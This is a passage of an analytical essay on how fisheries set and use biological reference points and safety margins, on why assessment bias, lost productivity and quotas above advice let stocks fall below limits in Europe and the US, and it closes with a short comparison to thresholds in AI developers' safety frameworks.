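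A regional average can hide the state of individual stocks. In ICES's *Celtic Seas ecoregion* (2025), the average spawning stock is above MSY Btrigger in every group of species, but Celtic Sea cod, haddock and whiting are below it.

Results vary in other regions. In the Bay of Biscay and off the Iberian coast, many stocks are near their highest recorded biomass or well above Blim. Eastern Baltic cod has shown no sign of recovery even though its targeted fishery closed in 2020, and CCB's *NGOs to EU decision makers* (2025) records zero-catch advice for both 2026 and 2027. Barents Sea cod is inside the buffer, below Bpa but above Blim, and is declining after years of moderate to poor recruitment, according to Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025). The buffer was designed for this situation, yet managers had set the 2025 quota above the scientific advice.

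Boats may still catch some fish from stocks under zero-catch advice. For 2026, this advice applied to eight of the stocks that the EU shares with the United Kingdom or Norway. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), the parties agreed small limits for accidental catches so that boats could keep fishing for other species in the same waters. The limit for Northern Shelf cod was 14,034 tonnes.

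The EU's yearly monitoring covers more stocks but uses Bpa instead of Blim. Nord and Doerner report that, among 50 stocks with both reference points, the share outside safe biological limits (below Bpa or fished above Fpa) fell from 80% in 2003 to 39% in 2023.

The same figures imply that between 10 and 19 of the 50 stocks, or 20 to 38%, were below Bpa. Ten stocks were outside safe limits although fleets fished them at or below FMSY. ICES does not let FMSY exceed Fpa, so these ten must have been below Bpa. Another ten were outside safe limits and fished above FMSY. At least one of these, mackerel, was outside them because of its fishing rate and not its biomass, so at most nine of this second group were below Bpa.

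That is closer to the design than it looks, because the rules allow a stock to be below Bpa much more often than below Blim. Suppose fleets fish a stock at the highest rate that passes the 5% test, and its biomass varies log-normally with a sigma of 0.4. If Bpa is set at 1.39 times Blim, the stock would be below Blim in 5% of years and below Bpa in about 21%. The European range runs from that second figure to nearly double it. But most stocks should do better than this example, because ICES often sets FMSY well below the highest rate that passes.

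### How far fishing pressure has fallen

Fleets fished about 67% of assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic above FMSY in 2003. By 2023 the share had fallen to 20% of 87 stocks, according to Nord and Doerner. In EU waters alone, it fell from just under 75% in 2004 to almost 20% in 2023 (Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, 2025, *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*).

A European Commission staff document published in June 2026 puts the share of stocks fished above FMSY at 31% in 2024, up from the earlier figure of 20%. Part of the rise may be real, since fishing pressure increased slightly in the Bay of Biscay and on stocks that range widely across the Atlantic. But the set of stocks in the calculation changes every year, so comparing the two figures may exaggerate the increase.

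Other published figures make European stocks look far worse, largely because they combine fishing pressure with biomass.

| Source of the count | Test for failure | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and Doerner, 87 stocks | Fishing above FMSY | About 20% |
| Nord and Doerner, 50 stocks | Biomass below Bpa or fishing above Fpa | 39% |
| Nord and Doerner, 50 stocks | Either of the above | 48% |
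| GEOMAR, northern EU waters | Overfished, shrunken or collapsed | About 70% |
| European Environment Agency, 270 stocks | Fails the fishing test, the biomass test or both | 72% |

The 70% comes from GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), an announcement by a German marine research centre whose scientists accuse European management of systemic failure. Zimmermann and colleagues, who work at Germany's federal fisheries institute, responded by citing the fall to almost 20%. The two sides count different things, since a stock that fleets now fish lightly can still be shrunken or collapsed. Nord and Doerner's data also give 70% if every stock without a Bpa and Fpa counts as a failure, but nobody knows whether those stocks are in trouble.

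The environment agency's count comes from Blue Marine Foundation's *Are fish stocks in the European Union healthy?* (2026). It covers all of Europe's seas, including the Mediterranean, where overfishing has been heavier. Of the 270 stocks counted, 76 pass both tests, 100 pass only one and 94 pass neither.

### Why lower pressure has not restored every stock

The Commission publishes average fishing pressure for three northern regions. Stocks are in better condition where fishing pressure is higher, the opposite of what one might expect.

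| Region | Average F in 2003 | Average F in 2023 | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater North Sea | 73% above FMSY | 5% below | Several at high biomass |
| Celtic Seas | 48% above FMSY | 40% below | More of them below Blim |
| Baltic Sea | 49% above FMSY | 39% below | No significant recovery |

The North Sea has the highest fishing pressure relative to FMSY of the three regions, and the healthiest stocks. Lighter fishing did not harm stocks in the other two regions. Low fishing pressure can be a sign that a stock is in trouble, because the advice rule lowers fishing mortality once the stock is below the trigger. Without that reduction, fishing mortality stays roughly the same if a stock and its catch both halve.

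FMSY is also based on how productive the stock was in the past. Suppose the invented stock from the first section becomes less productive, with its growth rate, r, falling from 0.4 to 0.25. The fleet keeps to an F of 0.2, which is still the official FMSY. The stock then settles at 80,000 tonnes, which is its Blim, but it would still count as sustainably fished in the monitoring. Its true FMSY has fallen to 0.125, but scientists would need years of data to detect the change.

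Even a stock that keeps its old productivity recovers slowly. If overfishing has reduced the invented stock to 40,000 tonnes and the fleet then cuts its fishing to FMSY, the stock takes almost five years to return to Blim. During that time it passes the test for fishing pressure but fails the one for biomass. Closing the fishery completely would shorten the recovery to two years.

Real stocks can also be below their biomass reference points when fishing is at or below FMSY. Eastern Channel sole is below Blim although boats fish it at or below that rate. Nord and Doerner report that whiting west of Scotland, sole in the northern Bay of Biscay, and sole in the Kattegat and nearby waters have fallen below Bpa since 2021 while fishing stayed below FMSY. Baird Maritime's *Stock decline prompts zero catch recommendation for North Sea horse mackerel* reports that none of ICES's catch scenarios,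 including zero catch, would increase that stock's spawning biomass by 2027.

Average biomass across all the assessed stocks in the EU's Atlantic waters rose by about 37% between 2003 and 2022. But the Commission warns that both biomass and recruitment now show signs of decline.

### The American counts

US officials count stocks subject to overfishing separately from stocks that are already overfished. The table combines NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* with the agency's figures for the two previous years.

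| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks subject to overfishing | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Overfished stocks | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Stocks rebuilt since 2000 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

At the end of 2024, 23 of the 372 US stocks with a known fishing status (6%) were subject to overfishing, and 42 of the 263 with a known biomass status (16%) were overfished. This 16% is not comparable with ICES's 5%, because the US threshold for "overfished" is usually much higher than Blim. A stock also leaves the overfished list once its biomass rises above that threshold, long before it is rebuilt. Ten of the 48 stocks in rebuilding plans were no longer overfished but not yet rebuilt.

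NOAA Fisheries announced that 21 stocks were on the overfishing list in 2023, the fewest ever. But *By the Numbers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, finds relatively little progress in reducing the number over the past decade. Any large improvement must therefore have come earlier, around the time annual catch limits took effect in 2010 and 2011 or before. Since the limits took effect, the rate of overfishing has been low and fairly steady.

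An overfishing rate of 6% looks far better than the councils' policies would imply. The Pacific council accepts a 45% chance of overfishing for most of its well-studied groundfish, and the Mid-Atlantic council accepts up to 49% for its most abundant stocks. If boats caught the full acceptable biological catch (ABC) of such stocks every year, and the estimates of uncertainty were right, nearly half of them would actually be subject to overfishing at any time.

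Part of the gap is real, because many fleets catch less than the ABC. Councils may set the catch limit below the ABC, and about 91% of stocks stayed within their limits in 2024. But catches would have to be very low to explain the whole gap. With a sigma of 0.5, a fleet would have to catch no more than about 46% of the estimated overfishing limit (OFL) to reduce the chance of overfishing to 6%. Catches that low are plausible for a species that few boats seek, but less so for the main commercial species.

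The rest of the gap comes from how officials decide whether overfishing occurred. For many stocks, NOAA Fisheries compares the year's catch with the estimated OFL. The ABC is below that estimate by design, so a fleet that keeps to its ABC is never counted as overfishing, even if its catch exceeds the true OFL. If every fleet caught exactly its ABC at a P* of 0.45, the official rate of overfishing would be zero and the true rate would be 45%. For these stocks, the count measures how well managers keep catches within limits, not whether the buffer was wide enough.

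A new stock assessment is a better check, but it may come several years later. In 2024, new assessments showed that fleets had been taking too large a share of Mid-Atlantic golden tilefish and Puerto Rican spiny lobster, and both stocks went on the overfishing list. South Atlantic blueline tilefish went on the list because boats had caught too much that year. The catch comparison cannot detect the kind of error that put golden tilefish on the list, which is the kind P* is meant to cover.

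### Whether the limits caused the improvement

These counts cannot isolate the effect of a catch limit or a control rule, because too much else changed at the same time. The Commission attributes the fall in European fishing pressure to restrictions on fishing effort, better monitoring and catch limits closer to scientific advice. The European fleet has also been shrinking, and in 2025 it lost about 1% of its vessels and 1.8% of its tonnage. In the United States, the 2006 law introduced both annual limits and a requirement to correct overruns, and the count of rebuilt stocks starts ten years before those limits took effect.

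Fishing pressure can fall a long way without precautionary points, as a rough comparison with the Mediterranean and Black Seas shows. Mediterranean assessments have no Bpa or Fpa, and managers in the western Mediterranean mainly limit days at sea. Average fishing mortality in the two seas still fell from almost twice FMSY in 2007 to 8% below it in 2023, according to the Commission.

The comparison is weak, however. Much of the drop came after 2019, and Nord and Doerner suspect the figures overstate it. Many of the stocks that scientists recently added to the calculation are small fish such as sardines, which boats had been catching less because of changes in local markets. Biomass has not risen to match. Even in 2022, fleets were fishing about half of the assessed stocks above FMSY, a much larger share than in the Atlantic.

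Pacific bluefin tuna is a clearer case of catch cuts followed by recovery. The population reached a historic low in 2009, and international commissions then sharply reduced the catch of young and adult fish. NOAA Fisheries declared the stock rebuilt in 2024, ten years ahead of schedule, and American boats could expect an 80% larger catch in 2025. The cuts very probably helped, but the stock grew much faster than scientists had predicted, so good recruitment or an overly pessimistic model must explain part of the result.

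European outcomes are also a poor test of ICES's rule as written, because ministers often depart from it. *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026) found that only 31 of the 79 catch limits the United Kingdom negotiated for 2026 followed scientific advice. A stock may therefore be below Blim because the buffer was too narrow or because ministers did not apply it.

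### Stocks and errors that the counts miss

The assessments used to set catch limits are also used to judge them. If an assessment estimates twice as many fish as there are, a stock at half of BMSY and fished at twice FMSY appears to be exactly on target for both, and it counts as a success until a later assessment corrects the error. Underestimates make a healthy stock look depleted, but they are less dangerous because managers respond by cutting the catch.

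Figures on stock status leave out unassessed stocks. In the United States, 150 of 522 stocks have no known overfishing status. The share of all stocks subject to overfishing would be 4% if none of these were and 33% if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely. Officials know the overfishing status of 87% of the most heavily targeted stocks, so the gap in knowledge is smaller where most of the fishing takes place. About half of all stocks have no known biomass status.

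The European gap is wider. ICES gives advice on 247 stocks that live at least partly in EU waters. Of these, 120 are data-limited, and the count of stocks outside safe biological limits covered only 50. The missing stocks may be doing worse than the others. Nord and Doerner show average biomass rising since 2007 for fully assessed stocks in EU Atlantic waters. They show it apparently falling since 2017 for data-limited stocks with a survey index, but with wide uncertainty. The monitoring also gives each stock equal weight, so the recovery of a small stock can offset the collapse of a large one.

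Finally, a stock's status can change because the assessment method changed, even if the stock itself did not. One of the two American stocks declared rebuilt in 2022 qualified because of changes to its reference points, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters*. Sailfish in the western Atlantic were classified as overfished in 2024 partly because a new assessment used a stricter threshold. In Europe, the monitoring committee changed how it averages fishing pressure, which lowered the estimates for every year. It now regards the trends as reliable but not the absolute values, and advises care in comparing the average with FMSY.

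The 2021 ICES workshop found that Blim itself may also be too low for many stocks. If ICES raised every Blim to at least 10% of unfished biomass, more stocks could be below their limits even though their biomass hadn't changed.

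## Why stocks fell through the buffers

Fisheries scientists usually size a buffer to the scatter in their estimates. Such a buffer works if the estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, if the stock stays about as productive as it was, and if managers follow the advice. Each of these conditions has failed in well-documented fisheries. Scientists have best measured the first failure, in which many assessments overestimate the stock for years at a time.

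### What a constant error does to a margin

Scatter makes an estimate too high in some years and too low in others, whereas bias makes it wrong in the same direction every year. The stock in the earlier example has a Blim of 100,000 tonnes, a sigma of 0.2 and a Bpa of 139,000 tonnes. If the assessment runs 50% too high, a stock assessed at Bpa holds about 93,000 tonnes (139,000 / 1.5), which is 7% below Blim. The scatter still applies around that figure, so the chance that the stock is below Blim is 65% rather than 5%.

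The same problem affects catch limits. For the invented stock, an estimated OFL of 40,000 tonnes gives an ABC of 38,200 tonnes at a sigma of 0.36 and a P* of 0.45. If the assessment overestimates the OFL by 20%, the true OFL is around 33,300 tonnes and the permitted catch is 15% above it. The chance of overfishing is then 65% instead of 45%.

Both results come from one formula. If estimates are on average b times the truth, the real risk is

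risk = Φ(ln(b) / sigma − z),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets, and z is the value that matches the risk managers accepted.

| Assessment too high by | Chance of being below Blim when assessed at Bpa (sigma 0.2) | Chance of overfishing at a P* of 0.45 (sigma 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 12% | 56% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% |
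| 50% | 65% | 84% |
| 100% | 97% | 96% |

Because the formula divides the bias by sigma, a given bias raises the real risk more when scientists believe their estimate is precise. With a 20% overestimate and an accepted risk of 5%, the real risk is 13% at a sigma of 0.36, 23% at 0.2 and 57% at 0.1. More data from the same surveys can therefore make a stock less safe if they reduce the reported error, and so the margin, without reducing the bias. The American rule for dolphins and seals avoids this with a separate recovery factor for bias, which Bpa and P* lack.

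### How far assessments miss

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, tried to measure the bias across 230 stocks, which include most of the world's largest fisheries. They collected 986 assessments and made 756 comparisons. Each compared an older assessment's estimate of spawning biomass in its final year, the figure that managers act on, with the newest assessment's estimate for the same year. To put all stocks on one scale, they divided each estimate by the highest biomass in the stock's record.

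The older assessments had been too high for 152 of the stocks (66%), and the average overestimate was 11.5%. At a sigma of 0.2, a bias of that size raises the chance that a stock assessed at Bpa is below Blim from 5% to 14%.

The large errors matter more. In 17% of the comparisons the old estimate was more than 1.5 times the new one, and in 8.5% it was more than double. A margin of 1.39 would therefore have been too small for more than one assessment in six, and a margin that failed only 5% of the time would have had to exceed a factor of two. In 2002, Sparholt and Bertelsen had put it at 2.85 for ICES stocks. The log-normal curve behind the usual formulas also understates how often such large errors occur. Half of the old estimates were between 0.90 and 1.32 times the new ones, and a log-normal distribution with the same middle half would put fewer than 2% of estimates above double.

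The errors also depended on the state of the stock, and were worst for collapsed stocks, which most needed a margin. With 14 years of hindsight, the original estimates turned out to be about twice as high as they should have been for collapsed stocks (those below 10% of their maximum) and about 19% too low for stocks near their maximum.

The overestimation was also concentrated in the final year or two of each assessment, which produces what Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. If a stock holds steady at 50,000 tonnes, an assessment might estimate the early years correctly but put the latest year at 65,000. Managers would then think the stock was growing and larger than it really was. The next assessment would correct that year to 50,000 but overestimate its own latest year, so the false upturn would appear again.

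The newest assessments show that 13 of the 230 stocks have collapsed and 41 are below 20% of their maximum. If these assessments have the same bias as earlier ones, the true numbers are 24 and 53. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments are less biased. The bias was larger in fast-warming waters and smaller for stocks with long records.

Other scientists disputed the method. In Saving Seafood (2024), a fishing industry news service, Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth called the findings "invalid", partly because the newest assessment may be just as wrong as the old ones. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington said that many of the proposed remedies were already in place, and that managers often review past errors and correct for them.

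Cadrin's objection does little to weaken the 11.5% estimate of average bias. Random errors in the newest assessments would make the comparisons noisier but wouldn't change the average. If the newest assessments are also too high, the true bias is larger than 11.5%. The estimate would overstate the bias only if the newest assessments were too low.

The objection has more force against the figures for collapsed stocks, because Edgar and colleagues used the newest assessment to decide which stocks had collapsed. Suppose every stock is truly at 40% of its maximum, and every assessment, old or new, is equally likely to put it at 32% or 50%. For the stocks that the newest assessment puts at 32%, the old estimates will look 25% too high on average, although no assessment is biased. In a rough calculation where the assessments have a sigma of 0.36 and true stock sizes are spread log-normally around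 45% of the maximum with a sigma of 0.8, sorting alone makes old estimates look about 30% too high for a collapsed stock and 13% too low for a stock at its maximum. Sorting could therefore explain most of the 19% but much less than half of the doubling, so a good part of the bias in depleted stocks is probably real.

Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published alongside the study, accepted its findings and asked why scientists who knew of a strong bias had not corrected for it. They blamed models that have more than 40 parameters, some of which modellers set to values that have worked before, and that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is. They advised managers in strong doubt to use the lower confidence limit of the estimate, not its middle. This would correct only part of a large bias. If an assessment with a sigma of 0.2 is twice the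 true value, the lower end of its 95% interval is still 35% above the true value.

### New England: smaller catches than planned, and overfishing anyway

The cod, haddock and flounders off New England are the best-studied case of a buffer that failed because of biased stock assessments. Managers aimed, in most cases, to keep fishing mortality at or below 75% of FMSY. At that target, they could overestimate stock size by up to 33% before the fleet exceeded FMSY.

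Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish*, compared the targets managers set from 2004 onwards with what later assessments found. Catches averaged 29% below target, but harvest rates were 151% above target because there were far fewer fish than managers believed. Assessments overestimated biomass 71% of the time, and by 64% on average.

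| Stock | Catch as a share of target | Fishing rate as a multiple of target | Average error in estimated biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Bank yellowtail flounder | 70% | 5.4 | +213% |
| Gulf of Maine cod | 82% | 4.8 | +101% |
| Witch flounder | 60% | 3.6 | +149% |
| Georges Bank haddock | 37% | 0.95 | +36% |
| Pollock | 51% | 0.47 | −30% |

An overestimate of 64% cannot by itself explain such high fishing rates, because with catches 29% below target it would make the fishing rate only about 16% too high. A few extreme stocks pull the average up, and managers also based their targets on forecasts running two to five years past the last data. Wiedenmann and Jensen repeated the forecasts for nine stocks, correcting one input at a time. The starting number of fish was the largest source of error in 73% of cases. Poor recruitment made matters worse. In 10 of 14 stocks it had been lower since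 2004 than before, and in six it was less than half its earlier average.

Wiedenmann and Jensen tested whether managers could have used either of two warning signs to tell which assessments to distrust. One was the error reported for each assessment's biomass estimate. The other was Mohn's rho, which scientists calculate by removing the latest years of data one at a time, refitting the model, and averaging how far the shortened runs differ from the full one. Neither predicted the eventual error. The reported error explained 0.2% of the variation in it, and rho explained 3%.

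Scientists often correct an estimate by dividing it by 1 plus rho, but this can correct too little or too much. The 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod had a rho of 0.2, but its biomass estimate turned out to be 293% too high. The correction would still have left it at more than three times the later figure. For yellowtail flounder off southern New England in 2002, rho was 1.02 and the estimate was 22% too high, so the correction would have made it 40% too low.

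The size of the error also depends on which later model is right. For Gulf of Maine cod, the average overestimate is 101% if natural mortality has stayed constant and 54% if it has doubled in recent years. Cadrin's point about hindsight applies here, although the estimates were much too high under either model. Nobody has established why estimates were too high for so many stocks in the region at once.

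Wiedenmann and Jensen asked whether a better buffer would have helped in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?* (2019). For nine stocks, they calculated the OFL in hindsight, meaning the catch that would have produced FMSY according to the most recent accepted assessment. Between 2004 and 2012, the target catch exceeded this figure 94% of the time and was more than double it 71% of the time.

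They then recalculated the targets under 378 combinations of rules. One was a P* rule modelled on the Mid-Atlantic council's, which lowers the accepted risk as biomass falls. Even with the error set at 100% of the estimate, this rule on its own left the average target between three and five times the hindsight OFL. The most effective single change was to stop using forecasts, which had mostly predicted growth that did not occur, and hold the catch at the level implied by the last biomass estimate. This lowered the typical target by 37%.

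Only combinations of measures brought the chance of overfishing below 50%. Together, the P* rule, the rho correction and an end to forecasting lowered the average target to about 55% of the hindsight OFL, excluding Georges Bank haddock in the last three years. Setting targets that far below the OFL on average also gives up catch from stocks that scientists had assessed correctly. Wiedenmann and Jensen chose these nine stocks knowing that most had been overfished, which makes strict rules look better.

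The fleets would still have gained from more caution. According to the 2018 study, keeping to the intended harvest rates would have cut the combined catch of these nine stocks by 45% in 2004, but by 2014 the catch would have been more than double what boats actually landed. Over the whole period the fleets would have earned an extra $126 million, including $86 million from haddock.

### The dispute over the western Baltic

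In May 2025, *Systemic failure of European fisheries management*, by Froese, Steiner and colleagues, brought the argument about bias into European politics. Its main example is the western Baltic, where the cod and herring fisheries have collapsed while the less heavily fished plaice, flounder and dab have held steady or increased. Froese had also co-written the commentary on Edgar and colleagues.

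According to GEOMAR, where Froese works, the error grew at every step. ICES repeatedly forecast more fish than appeared and predicted recoveries that never came. The European Commission often proposed a higher catch than ICES had advised, and ministers approved the proposal or raised it further. Froese and colleagues call this the overfishing ratchet. In some years the quota exceeded the number of fish in the water, and boats did not catch all of it because the last fish cost more to catch than they were worth. By 2022, landings from the western Baltic were less than a tenth of what healthy stocks could have supplied.

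New England's fleets also caught less than their targets and still fished several stocks far too hard, so unfilled quotas don't show that the quotas did no harm.

Zimmermann and colleagues blame the collapse largely on environmental change. Fertiliser run-off and warming have spread oxygen-poor water into the western Baltic, and seals, cormorants and parasites have increased. Models are based on past data, so forecasts tend to be too optimistic when conditions deteriorate faster than ever before. The researchers acknowledge this bias but deny that it was intentional. They write that ICES has corrected its assessments for systematic errors since 2020, and that from 2020 to 2023 ministers set cod quotas below the scientific advice. They add that fishing has fallen so far over the past decade that it no longer significantly affects the two stocks.

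Their most direct answer to the charge of overestimation is scientists' 2025 check of 63 ICES stocks. Spawning biomass forecasts differed from the figures observed a year later by an average of 3%.

A low average error across all stocks can hide large overestimates for depleted ones. If forecasts for ten depleted stocks were 50% too high and forecasts for the other 53 were 6% too low, the average would still be 3%. Edgar and colleagues found roughly this pattern of overestimates for depleted stocks and underestimates for healthy ones. The 3% is almost certainly an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel, because otherwise it would be far smaller than any error measured elsewhere in fisheries. The comparison also covers only one year, and the "observed" biomass comes from an assessment that shares nearly all its data, and any lasting error, with the previous one. The figure is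 good evidence that ICES's short-term forecasts have no large average bias across all stocks. To settle the dispute, ICES would have to publish the same comparison for stocks below Bpa alone, over five or ten years.

The cause of the collapse matters more for assigning blame than for setting the quota, which should have come down sooner in either case. Froese holds that overfishing was strong enough to collapse the stocks by itself, while Zimmermann and colleagues hold that the environment now dominates. But if the environment had made the stocks less productive, they could also support less fishing. *When Will They Ever Learn?*, a comment by Charles Berkow (2021) for Stockholm University, reported that as late as September 2021, ICES recommended cutting the cod quota by more than 80% in one step. Managers who had been tracking a stock accurately should rarely need to make such a large cut.

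Froese and colleagues want a new scientific body, as independent as a central bank, to set catch limits that ministers may not exceed. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that ICES is already independent and that unelected scientists should not decide, for example, how long fishing businesses must wait for a stock to recover. A binding ceiling would stop ministers from setting limits above the scientific advice, but it would not correct bias in the stock estimates, because the new body would have to use the same survey and catch data.

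Since 2020, ministers have not always kept catch limits within the scientific advice. According to Seas At Risk, an association of environmental groups, ICES advised a catch of no more than 24 tonnes of western Baltic cod for 2025, but ministers allowed 266 tonnes as bycatch so that boats could keep fishing for flatfish. ICES then advised no catch for 2026 and 2027. Recruitment has been weak since 2016, and closing the targeted fishery has not revived it.

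### A stock that starved

Snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, declined much faster than Baltic cod. More than ten billion crabs disappeared between 2018 and 2021. In *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (2023), Szuwalski and colleagues compared possible causes, including fishing, predators, cannibalism and disease, and concluded that the crabs had most likely starved during a marine heatwave. Warm water speeds up a crab's metabolism, and there were unusually many crabs on the seabed, so the population needed roughly four times as much food energy in 2018 as in 2017.

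Managers learned of the collapse late. The pandemic prevented the summer 2020 survey, and Alaska raised the catch limit that autumn by about a third, to some 20,400 tonnes. The 2021 survey revealed the loss. Alaska cut the limit to about 2,500 tonnes, and in October 2022 it closed the fishery for the first time. It reopened the fishery two years later with a limit of about 2,100 tonnes, which it roughly doubled in 2025.

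No practical buffer could have kept the crabs above a limit. A stock that loses 90% of its biomass has to start at ten times its limit to stay above it. If the limit is 20% of unfished biomass, the stock would have to start at twice its unfished level, which is impossible even without fishing. A margin for assessment error is not meant for such an event. A faster response could have helped, either from a survey that year or from a rule that lowers the catch when a survey is missing. The Pacific council's growing sigma is such a rule, but at a P* of 0.45, one missed year would lower the catch by less than 1%.

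Slower losses of productivity, like those in the Baltic and New England, are easier to miss. They can leave the official FMSY too high, and a buffer for errors in biomass does not cover that error.

### Quotas above the advice

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic migrate through the waters of several countries, which have never agreed on how to share them and each set their own quota. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, these quotas have led to catches that exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39% over 15 years.

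A 39% overrun would use up all of a buffer set for a 5% risk at a sigma of 0.2. But ICES puts no such buffer on the catch from a healthy stock, so mackerel boats had no margin below FMSY and fished above it.

Fishing the invented stock at 1.39 times FMSY leaves 122,000 tonnes in the long run, well below the 200,000 that gives the largest yield but above its Blim of 80,000. If the assessment also overestimates the stock by 20%, the fleet fishes at 1.67 times FMSY and the stock settles at 66,000 tonnes, below Blim. The 20% error alone would have left 160,000. Overruns and bias multiply, so a margin large enough for either one can be too small for both.

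Something like this seems to have happened to mackerel. In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026, down 70% from 576,958 tonnes for 2025 (Saving Seafood, 2025). ICES (2025) gave three reasons for the cut: the stock had declined; a revised assessment had changed ICES's view of the stock; and biomass was below Blim, so the advice rule required a lower fishing rate to give the stock a 50% chance of being back above Blim in 2027. Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025) adds that fishing pressure was above both FMSY and Fpa. The assessment gives less weight to catches before 2000 because scientists suspect that boats considerably under-reported them.

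In November 2025 the EU asked the other members of the regional fisheries commission to keep to this advice, but most refused, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). The following month the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom agreed among themselves on a limit of about 299,000 tonnes for 2026. That was close to half of the 2025 advice, a severe cut for the fleets, but still around 70% above what ICES had advised for that year.

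According to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the four also want a long-term management strategy in operation for the autumn 2026 talks on the 2027 catch. ICES agreed to simulate possible harvest control rules and scheduled the results for 30 September 2026, together with its advice for 2027. It would not base that advice on any of the rules, because not all of the stock's managers had joined the request. A control rule would set how far the total catch falls when the stock declines. The countries would still have to agree on how to divide the cut, and disagreement over that has kept their quotas above the advice.

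Norway and Russia exceeded the advice for north-east Arctic cod by much less, but this is the Barents Sea stock that was already inside its buffer. For 2025, scientists advised a catch of 311,587 tonnes and the two countries set a quota of 340,000, 9% more. In *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2025*, Howell, Aune and colleagues (2025) lowered the advice for 2026 to 269,440 tonnes. They attributed the weaker outlook partly to the excess quota and partly to new data on the cod's weight and maturity, which reduced the estimate of the stock. The countries cut the 2026 quota to 285,000 tonnes, about 6% above the advice.

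A buffer can absorb a downward revision like this one, but if managers also use it to allow extra catch, less remains for the next error. Howell and colleagues expected the stock to stabilise and then rise slightly if managers followed the scientific advice, and warned that setting more quotas above the advice would increase the risk of the stock falling below Blim. The cod have not produced a strong year class since 2005, so the stock would take a long time to recover from a mistake.

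ICES suspended Russian participation in 2022, and a joint Russian and Norwegian group now does the assessment. The group uses the methods and control rule that the two countries had already agreed on, so the suspension does not explain the high quotas.

Ministers exceed advice because lowering the risk by a few more percentage points can require large catch cuts, which are hard to defend to a fishing port. Seas At Risk reports that ICES's main 2026 advice for herring in the Gulf of Bothnia allowed a catch of up to 62,684 tonnes, with a 9 to 10% chance that the stock would be below Blim in 2027. To bring that chance down to the 5% in the Baltic plan's rule, the catch could not exceed 25,560 tonnes. That 59% cut would roughly halve the risk for one year.

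### The limit that moved

A stock can also return to the right side of its limit because scientists move the limit. This happened to northern cod in 2023, a year before Canada ended the moratorium that followed the stock's 1992 collapse.

The old limit was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period in which the stock had produced even moderate recruitment. In later assessments this came to roughly 800,000 tonnes. Scientists at Canada's fisheries department then extended the start of their population model from 1983 back to 1954. With three more decades of recruitment and spawning biomass to compare, they set a new limit of about 315,000 tonnes. In 2024 they put the stock at around 340,000 tonnes, which is 43% of the old limit and 8% above the new one.

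One can read the change as an overdue correction. A ten-year average is a crude way to find the point where recruitment suffers. A 70-year record that includes a large stock, a collapse and a partial recovery is much better evidence, and it meets the conditions ICES's study group had set for such estimates. Keeping a limit that scientists no longer believe in would close a fishery for no biological reason. By the new measure, the stock had been out of the lowest category since about 2016.

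The other reading is that the stock's official status changed because the threshold was lowered, not because the fish recovered. The stock had barely grown since about 2017. The change was also what fishers and politicians wanted, after three decades of pressure to reopen the fishery. Government documents released later in 2024 indicated that the department's officials had recommended keeping the moratorium. The minister instead reopened the commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000 under the small fishery allowed during the moratorium. The quota for 2025 was 38,000 tonnes.

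The evidence for the new limit is better than the evidence for the old one, and the critics have a stronger case against reopening the fishery than against revising the limit. Even with no bias, a sigma of 0.2 means that a stock estimated at 8% above its limit has a 35% chance of being below it, and the history of northern cod gives little reason to assume no bias. ICES's 5% formula would put the precautionary point for the new limit at about 438,000 tonnes, nearly 100,000 tonnes more than scientists estimated the stock to be when the fishery reopened.

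## Limits, triggers and margins in AI safety frameworks (2023 to 2026)

Companies that build AI also set limits on things they can only estimate, such as how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023 and included a numerical margin, which it dropped a year later. Its current policy has no numerical margin, and neither does OpenAI's framework of April 2025 or Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

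### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations, above which developers face stricter requirements. Developers can easily measure compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need further scrutiny.

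A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a person with a science degree through making a known pathogen. Capabilities indicate danger better than compute does, and developers can test for them. Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards.

A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

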